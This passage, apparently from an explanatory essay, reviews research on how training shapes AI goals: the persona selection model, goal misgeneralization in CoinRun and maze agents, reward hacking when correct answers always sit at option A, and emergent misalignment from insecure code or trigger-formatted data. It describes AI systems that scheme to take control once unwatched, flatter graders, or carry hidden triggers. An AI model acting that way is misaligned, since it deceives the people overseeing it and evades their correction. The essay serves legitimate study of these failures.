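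This gives optimists a good answer to gerrymandered goals, but a more limited one to scheming. "Help the user until supervision ends, then take control" looks like grue as a rule about behaviour, but the goal behind it need not be grue-like. A model whose constant goal is to gain more computing power, and which can detect when people are watching, would behave that way without any date or exception in its goal. Much of the dispute over simplicity is about whether training favours simple behaviour or simple goals.

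### Natural abstractions

Ordinary concepts may rest on more than habits of speech. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that many human concepts are natural abstractions, which very different learners would find useful. An abstraction summarizes the information about a thing that matters to things far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules have no noticeable effect on a distant observer, because random disturbances along the way wipe out that information. What remains is roughly what the word "tree" conveys. A learner with limited memory needs such summaries to make predictions. In neural networks of many designs, researchers have found single neurons, or simple combinations of several, that respond to trees.

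Wentworth thought that human values might work similarly, because "human" is a natural abstraction much as "tree" is, and people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple form.

Representing human values is easier than locating them within the representation. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain all the information about that person's values, but nobody could use it to pursue those values without first finding them in the simulation. Wentworth hoped that training on human feedback would locate the values a model represents. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, but a model that already represents human values could score well by using that representation, so it might never learn the quirks of the people who give the feedback.

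The hope requires data good enough for human values to predict the scores well, yet noisy enough that the model does not find a better predictor in the process that produces the scores. Wentworth warned that there might be no such level of data quality and gave the step a 10 to 20 percent chance. Multiplying that by 70 percent gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with Wentworth's overall figure of about 10 percent for the near term. If there was time to experiment, the failure Wentworth most expected was a system optimized to look as though it was doing what people wanted.

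Friedl and colleagues' later theorem about learnable mistakes implies that the window closes once a model can predict the graders' errors. The window should therefore narrow as models improve, unless developers improve the feedback at the same pace. Wentworth estimated both that models would represent human values and that training would make them use that representation. Progress since 2020 has supported the first estimate much more clearly than the second.

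### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) proposed a more recent theory of how training connects a concept to a model's conduct. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argued that pretraining turns a language model into something like an author with a huge cast of characters. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same promotion, a model has to represent what each believes and wants. These learned characters, called personas, include real people, fictional people and fictional robots. On this view, later training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes whenever a user asks a question.

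The theory, which builds on earlier work by several researchers, gives a rule for predicting how training will generalize. For a prompt x and a rewarded answer y, ask what sort of character would give that answer. Training then makes the Assistant more like that character. In its most literal form, the rule is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

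The last term comes from pretraining. It plays the role that P(A) and P(B) played for the coding assistant, so the theory amounts to a claim about where language models' inductive bias comes from. Marks and colleagues think the theory is somewhat too strong if taken literally, because later training also teaches models things that no character in the text would account for.

Some of the evidence for the *persona selection model* comes from behaviour that nobody would have reason to reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AI in stories and essays.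 The theory also explains emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, and why the effect disappears if the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour. Anthropic's summary of the theory likens this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

Evidence like this would support the theory more if the predictions had come first, because people can usually name a character who would have done whatever a model turns out to do. If training on insecure code had left models otherwise well behaved, a defender could have replied that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm.

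Studies of models' internals offer a stricter test. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) states the implication that a pretrained model should already contain all the ingredients of the persona that appears after later training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for those ingredients in copies of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters, taken from 17 points in its pretraining. They had each copy continue passages about an evil character and about a harmless one, averaged its internal activity in each case, and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. Adding the difference back while the model wrote about something else made its text more evil. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

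Such directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, even though they were far from their final form. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity detected emotion in a text equally well before and after assistant training.

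These findings are good evidence that an assistant inherits its repertoire from pretraining, but they give no reason to think it inherits only the good parts. In OLMo-3, a stage of training that favoured some answers over others made evil and sycophantic responses weaker, but the same directions could still bring them out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that later training only tunes a persona's "volume". The undesirable characters are still available, and an unfamiliar situation might make one of them more probable.

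Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject came up. The system as a whole would then deceive its users, but an investigator who checked each character for honesty would find nothing wrong, because Bob would be sincere and Alice would not be the one answering.

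One of their experiments shows that later training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and had it continue the user's text. It wrote that the coin had landed on the puzzle's side 88 percent of the time, and on the other side 1 percent of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version of the model typically chose each side about half the time. Defenders of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant persona's preferences leaked into the user's text, and defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has acquired preferences. In either case, the model favored the task that developers would want it to favor.

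Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most of a model's behavior. Later training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing character is easier than building a new kind of agent. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Their impression was that they had not noticed the persona theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially. They still consider it plausible that the theory could become much less useful.

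### Representing a value and acting on it

A model that can simulate kind people can also simulate cruel ones, so its ability to simulate kindness does not show that it will act kindly. The same objection applies to any argument that infers a model's conduct from its grasp of human values. Wentworth already concedes this by separating learning values from pointing to them.

Carlsmith's remarks on pointers suggest that once a model has a concept, very few additional parameters may be enough to make it pursue that concept, and that a complicated concept need not require more than a simple one. That is encouraging about honesty. But making a model pursue approval or power would take just as few, so the small number of parameters doesn't tell us which goal training will produce.

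The persona selection model does better here because it ties concepts to characters who act on them. An honest character both represents the concept of honesty and tells the truth. The theory rules out many of the goals that make the counting argument alarming, since few characters in human writing have goals like maximizing hydrogen. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous conduct to come from recognizable traits such as ambition or resentment. But human writing also includes flatterers and employees who behave well only when the manager is present, so the theory still allows for an AI system that acts like them.

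Suppose, using invented numbers, that pretraining makes the character of an honest colleague nine times as probable as that of a flatterer. If both would give the same answers to every training question, the odds remain 9 to 1 however long training continues. Now suppose that graders reward a flattering answer to 20 questions, and that the flatterer would give such an answer with probability 0.9 and the honest colleague, out of politeness, with probability 0.6. Each example multiplies the flatterer's odds by 1.5. If the examples count as independent evidence, the 20 together multiply the odds by about 3,300, which puts the flatterer ahead by roughly 370 to 1. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule this exactly, but the example shows that a favourable starting point protects against ambiguous data much better than against data that are slightly but consistently wrong.

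Developers can also alter the model's starting point by changing its training text. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems, and they cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which more descriptions of benign AI during pretraining led to a more benign assistant. Adding such text changes which character the model is likely to adopt, without requiring any example of the situation that worries developers.

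### Characters that nobody has written

The text that models learn from contains no words by a real superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human. This is the main objection in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, which accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for the sake of argument. In the post's example, a friendly Claude controlling a robot will not kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine. The model can work this out because it has countless examples of how decent people treat babies. A superintelligence would face choices involving concepts no human author has ever had, so its model would have to extrapolate.

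People also extrapolate their values as they learn more, but the post argues that they do so by a different process and will therefore end up somewhere different. Large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics would, it argues, push the Claude persona towards superintelligence along a path that no human would choose for growing up. It also argues that human values are so intricate and fragile that a near miss would be fatal. When a commenter asked for more detail on how people acquire values, the author compared the situation to firing a paintball at a wall in the dark, then later shooting an arrow at the same wall and probably missing the paint.

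One commenter replied that humans trying to become far wiser would also have to change themselves by some technique without having seen a kind superintelligence to use as a model. Selecting embryos for intelligence might be fairly safe but could produce only limited gains, while direct changes to the brain might cause the same kinds of problems as reinforcement learning. The commenter added that this does not refute the post, since every route to greater intelligence might be dangerous for the same reason.

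The reply changes what the post needs to prove. If a lack of examples were enough to make extrapolation fail, it would fail for humans too, and the post would lose its standard of comparison. The argument must therefore rest on the difference between how humans form values and how training instills them in an AI. The post's author admits to not knowing in detail how human values form, and doesn't estimate how far apart the results would be. The argument is therefore a reason to regard the outcome as uncertain. Concluding that the outcome would be fatal requires the further claim that values are fragile.

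Other commenters questioned whether there would be a leap at all. Training proceeds in small steps, they argued, so a model would not suddenly discover that it was superintelligent and have to guess how such a being behaves. One expected that the motives developers had strengthened earlier would mostly persist. On that view, the danger is a persona that only ever appeared good and stops pretending once it has enough power. This brings back the original difficulty, because a sincere persona and an insincere one behave alike until then.

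Another reply is that developers could avoid superintelligent personas and aim instead for AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, leaving them the problem of controlling a superintelligence. The training text does contain characters like these, so the lack of superintelligent examples would not be an obstacle. But the researchers' employers would still have to judge their proposals. If the employers could not tell a sound proposal from a merely persuasive one, a researcher who wanted to solve the problem and one who wanted approval might submit the same proposal.

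## Small experiments that separate two goals which fit the same training

Researchers can observe inductive bias in small systems. They train a system in situations where two goals call for the same actions, then place it in a situation where the goals call for different actions and see what it does. The test is informative only if the system stays competent. If a robot falls over in an unfamiliar room, researchers can't tell where it was heading. They also need to know how often a system with the wrong goal would do the right thing by accident.

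### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known conflict test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

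An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent picked up the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A script that just moved right, jumping or ducking at random, picked it up in 55.50 percent. The agent's small advantage over the script could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score does not show that it half learned the intended goal.

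Both "go right" and "go to the wall" would have worked as proxies in training. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward and that the training method used to improve the agent's choices. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The critic and the component that chose actions therefore followed different proxies, although the same training run produced both. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour at the wall.

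When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. This second result supports the optimists, because the agent found coins in the left and middle of a level even though the training data contained none there.

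The same remedy worked more slowly in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within larger and larger regions around that corner. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

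In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a few conflicting examples may not be enough. Suppose each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the maximum reward on every level where the goals agree and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can stop with this agent. Like Friedl and colleagues' result about evaluation simulators, the theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

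Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing which levels the agent sees. A second algorithm searches for levels where the agent has the highest regret, meaning that its reward falls furthest below what the best possible agent would get. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the algorithm supplies more of those levels. An idealized form of the method guarantees nearly the best possible performance on the intended goal, on every mix of levels the algorithm can generate. In their experiments, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed. The guarantee assumes that developers can create situations where the two goals conflict and reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy when the situation involves cheese in a maze, but much harder when it involves an opportunity to escape human oversight.

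### The same training repeated

CoinRun agents made the same choice each time Langosco and colleagues repeated the training, but other systems vary from run to run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small final layer that produces the answer. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

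McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that a shortcut would get wrong. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that labels the second sentence as implied whenever it reuses words from the first will get this pair wrong. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. The average was 19 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so most of the models were relying heavily on the shortcut.

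Luck mattered more for some types of sentence than for others. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", no model got more than 4 percent right. Inductive bias thus led to the same wrong answer every time in some open cases, while the outcome in others depended on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the models using grammar and those using the shortcut lie in separate basins, meaning that gradually blending the parameters of one kind into the other produces models that do worse on the training task along the way. More training on the same data would therefore probably not have turned a model that used the shortcut into one that used grammar.

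Repeating an experiment can also show that the researchers had the wrong goals in mind. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about 20 percent of the time. After they fixed this, most agents still chose the gem.

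Their explanation involves how computers store images. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. Some agents had learned to find the line in the red grid and others in the green. An agent that uses only the green grid cannot see a red line against a black background, so we can't infer from its choice of the yellow gem whether it prefers colour or shape as people understand them. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, yet when Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a red line and a green line, those with a clear preference split roughly evenly. This preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line, and the rest remains unexplained.

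Rare outcomes are even harder to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to reach a white line, and only one combined high ability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. If an outcome occurs once in 512 runs, a developer who trained 20 agents would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing it. Developers of the largest models cannot afford to repeat a full training run even 20 times, so they have no direct way to tell whether their model is typical.

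### Do the choices follow a pattern?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied training with more than one stage, like that of today's language models. Their agents learned to reach an object in a small maze, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible objects, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, which gave 96 more agents and a total of 108 for the main analysis. They also trained another 190 agents, most of them with a second object in the maze that earned no reward, for an overall total of 298.

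Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Brown and Young added a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a training goal, which gave them 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair 100 times.

Nothing in the training required an agent's choices between these objects to be consistent. It could have favoured a red cross over a blue ring, the ring over a black plus sign and the plus sign over the red cross. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that

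P(A reached before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

No set of scores can describe circular preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time on average, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly stable rankings of objects, including many that had never earned them a reward. This gives some support to the pessimists' assumption that a trained system can pursue a coherent goal in unfamiliar situations, although ranking shapes in a maze is very different from having a lasting plan to gain power.

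Shape usually mattered more than colour in these rankings, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond favoured red things over diamonds. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, colour had seemed to matter more. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a rule such as "agents prefer colour" from one experiment will hold in another, even when both use mazes and similar image-processing networks.

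Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, although that stage rewarded neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to favour red more, but never favoured crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on the red cross.

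### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young devised a method, called latent policy gradients, that reproduces most of these effects with very few numbers. It treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed level L. In the simplest version, where every feature is equally easy to learn and an object has two of them, each feature gains

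(L − V) / 2,

where V is the object's value at the start of the stage. If L is 2 and all features start at zero, the values develop as follows.

| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. It needs only one more point, so red and cross gain half a point each. Cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, while diamond keeps its full value. The red diamond is now worth 2.5 and the red cross only 2, so in this simplified version the agent would still favour its old goal over the one it had just been trained to reach. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. A dog that has learned that a bell means food will learn little about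 a light that later comes on with the bell.

The full method lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the rest. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. Given only an agent's training history, it predicts which object in a pair the agent will reach more often. It was right for 87.71 percent of pairs, again excluding near-ties, compared with 77.28 percent for a version that considered only the last stage of training. The full method's accuracy was 79.03 percent when Brown and Young excluded the episodes in which an agent reached neither object.

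Those figures come from the data Brown and Young used to fit the method, but the method also did well on agents it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. Its average error, a standard measure of the distance between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that considered only the last stage and 0.378 for random guessing. This is the best evidence from small systems that developers could work out a training method's inductive bias in advance, which would let them estimate P(A) and P(B).

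Doing the same for a language model would be much harder. Brown and Young knew that their agents' preferences would concern colours and shapes, because the objects differed in nothing else. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that might matter to a language model. Brown and Young also needed results from thousands of conflict tests to fit their method, so it cannot help developers who are unable to run any. They trained only one agent for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the individual preferences would have been different with another random seed, although the averages over many agents should be more dependable.

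### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that would generalize badly, to study how reinforcement learning selects among behaviours a model already has. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions, identical except for a first line that labelled it "A" or "B". They fine-tuned the model on answers from two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

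Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model soon replied as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On the same kinds of question labelled B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. The model still had the knowledge, but as Alice it did not answer those questions. Training on questions labelled B had the reverse effect.

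The result did not depend on the model's size or on the labels. With a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, accuracy rose from 46 to 92 percent under the trained label and fell from 44 percent to zero under the other. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues removed the labels and had one character answer science questions and the other answer questions about reading passages. Rewarding correct answers about the passages lowered accuracy on the science questions from 36.5 percent to zero.

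These experiments show that training on one kind of task can make a model worse at another that needs the same knowledge. They provide little evidence about how often this happens by itself, because Barzdukas and colleagues put both characters into the model, a construction they describe as artificial. They also left out the character that developers would want, one who answers correctly under both labels. That character would have earned the same reward as Alice on questions labelled A, and the training data would not have favoured either.

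### How an early lead grows

A mathematical result in the same paper, Proposition 2.1, describes what would happen between Alice and Carol. It treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i produces a share w_i of the answers and earns an average reward r_i, and training can change only the shares. Each share depends on an adjustable number η_i:

w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

Gradient ascent on the model's average reward R̄ then changes each number at the rate

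dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄).

A policy's share grows when it earns more than the average reward, and every policy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. If two policies tie for the highest reward, r_i − R̄ is the same for both, but the factor w_i makes the one with the larger share gain more. Its lead keeps growing as long as some worse policy keeps the average below the highest reward.

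Suppose Carol starts with 30 percent of the answers, Alice with 20 percent, and a character who answers badly with the other 50 percent. By the time the bad character is down to 1 percent, the equation gives Carol about 82 percent and Alice 17 percent. Carol's lead has grown from 1.5 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1, although Carol never earned more than Alice. If their starting shares had been swapped, Alice would have ended up with about 82 percent.

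This differs from Bayesian updating, in which two goals that produce the same conduct keep the same relative odds however long training lasts. The difference comes from the algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, another method, would leave the ratio between tied policies unchanged. They did not establish how large the lead eventually grows under the ordinary method. Real training also changes the policies themselves, which the proposition holds fixed.

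The main Alice and Bob experiment does not test this part of the proposition, because Alice was the only character who could earn full reward under label A. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing it. They labelled questions with years and trained a model on three characters, who answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 and refused later ones. The three characters accounted for 80, 15 and 5 percent of the examples. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 rewarded the second and third characters equally, and afterwards the model answered as the second character 81 percent of the time. The ratio of the second character to the third rose from 3 to 1 in the examples to at least 4 to 1, as the proposition would predict. The experiment was designed instead to show that a model could keep failing on future questions even if developers retrained it every year, and accuracy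 on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

An early lead can support either side of the debate. If pretraining leaves an honest persona ahead of a flattering one and both earn full reward, this kind of training would widen the honest persona's lead. But if flattery earned slightly more, the flattering persona would still overtake it, as in the earlier example of the colleague and the flatterer.

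### When the right answer is always A

CoinRun agents begin with random parameters and no concept of a coin, so their mistakes are weak evidence against the view that pretrained models generalize as people intend. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a conflict test on pretrained language models without first planting any characters in them. They rewarded the models for correct answers to multiple-choice maths problems in which the right option was always A, so "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward. They then shuffled the options so that A was no longer always correct.

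Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, chose A 94 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. The larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept solving the problems. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models learn the shortcut.

Some models chose A even after working out the right answer. A second language model judged that in about 66 percent of replies from a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the written reasoning supported the correct option but the final choice was wrong. The shortcut of choosing A also carried over to other subjects. When a smaller Qwen2.5 model had to choose between a harmful course of action and honest work, it picked the harmful one 84 percent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This result comes from a single question asked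 repeatedly, but it shows how a trivial rule learned from correct maths answers can lead to a harmful choice.

Mishra and colleagues then gave the affected models 200 more steps of training with the options shuffled. Only some recovered almost completely on maths. In two of its three training runs, the smaller Qwen2.5 model still chose A on about 84 percent of questions about biology, logic and other subjects. CoinRun agents did much better when a few coins were placed at random from the start of training, and Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences through later training. These results suggest that varied data are more useful before a system learns a proxy than afterwards, although nobody has compared the two directly in the same system.

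The percentages are not estimates of p, the chance that a deployed system makes the unintended choice. Langosco and colleagues put every coin in the same place, and Mishra and colleagues put every right answer at A, to make the two goals impossible to tell apart in training. Developers of the most capable models train on far more varied tasks and try to remove such regularities when they notice them. Their models may still learn proxies from regularities that nobody has noticed, but experiments with deliberately chosen regularities do not measure how often this happens.

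## Experiments on how narrow training spreads in language models

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can change its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

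### Insecure code

The examples fit an assistant that only writes insecure code as well as they fit a malicious one. A question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" can distinguish the two. Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions of this kind and had another model grade the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time after training. The rate rose to 65 percent when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble a coding task.

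A thoroughly malicious assistant would have scored far above 20 percent, and one that had only learned to write insecure code would have scored near zero. GPT-4o behaved more like a mixture of the two, and it behaved maliciously more often when the conversation resembled the training data.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models also behaved well on the eight questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

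The answers in the teaching dataset were indistinguishable from those in the original, yet only the original made the models broadly misaligned. The datasets differed in what the answers implied about the assistant giving them. Supplying a flawed program to a teacher who asked for one does not suggest the bad intentions that slipping a flaw into a customer's program does.

### Bird names and ninety harmless facts

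Later experiments removed the bad behaviour from the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds. The model began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The data fit both "uses old names for birds" and "belongs to the nineteenth century", and the trained model's behaviour matched the second description.

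Another dataset contained 90 answers to personal questions, such as a favourite composer (Wagner), which all matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The researchers left out politics, and no single answer identified him, so a filter that inspects training examples one at a time would pass them all. They gave the 90 answers a distinctive format and mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples. When a user asked for that format and then asked the model's name, GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time, and it also expressed his political views. Without the format, it behaved normally. Evans said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026) that the same method worked with US presidents, including early ones who are written about far less online.

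Both results make sense to people. Anyone who read a long list of obsolete bird names might guess that the writer lived long ago, and a historian might recognize Hitler from enough of his tastes. But the optimists' position conflates generalizing in a way people recognize with generalizing in the way developers intended. The developers of the bird model wanted old bird names at most, and the model generalized to a coherent human idea they had not asked for. The experiments are good evidence that models rely on concepts people share, but much weaker evidence that a model will pick the concept its developers had in mind.

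Sometimes it is hard to find even a human concept that explains how the training spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on the open-ended questions, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model took the odd tastes as a sign of ill will. This may be right, but the explanation carries less weight because it came after the result, and few people would have predicted it from the data.

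### Why the broad description wins

Evans's explanation is based on the character that the model plays. An assistant who secretly sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very strange person, and pretraining text contains hardly anyone like that. A generally malicious assistant is much more familiar, so it starts with a higher probability. This explanation applies the persona selection model to a particular case. It has some direct support, because when OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

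Evans also told Qureshi that "we don't have a full explanation of exactly why this happens". Neural networks can learn very specific habits, so a model could learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning leads to the broad one by default.

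How far the behaviour spreads turns out to be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and many other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

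Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

Here p_trained is the share of unsafe answers on the subject used in training, and p_new is the share on the new subject. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose, using made-up values, that α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to half of all medical questions would then give them to about 16 percent of repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 90 percent, the repair rate would rise to about 41 percent.

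Models from different families fell near the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's results from those of the other four, the predictions accounted for a median of 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent in flattery. Brown and Young had shown something similar for agents in mazes, but Mukherjee and colleagues found the regularity in language models, and without listing every feature that might matter.

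Changing most training settings only moved a model along its line, so less spread also meant less learning of the trained behaviour. A network processes text in a series of layers, and changing which layers were trained did alter the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, the slope from medical advice to repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The data were the same, so developers have some control over the inductive bias. But the choice of layers made almost no difference to the spread of flattery. Models that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport.

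### Doubts about the measurements

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude that narrow training broke up the misaligned models' usual assistant character without putting a coherent evil one in its place. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, and most gave many different answers and often failed to name their own developer. Nearly all the models also lost the ability to tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's, doing about as well as guessing.

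If they are right, emergent misalignment is weaker evidence for the pessimists' main fear, a system that competently pursues an unintended goal. An assistant with no settled character can still give dangerous advice, but it is less likely to carry out a long plan. Their results varied, though. GPT-4.1 mostly kept its identity after training on insecure code, and its answers became unstable only when they also told it to respond as a Python string.

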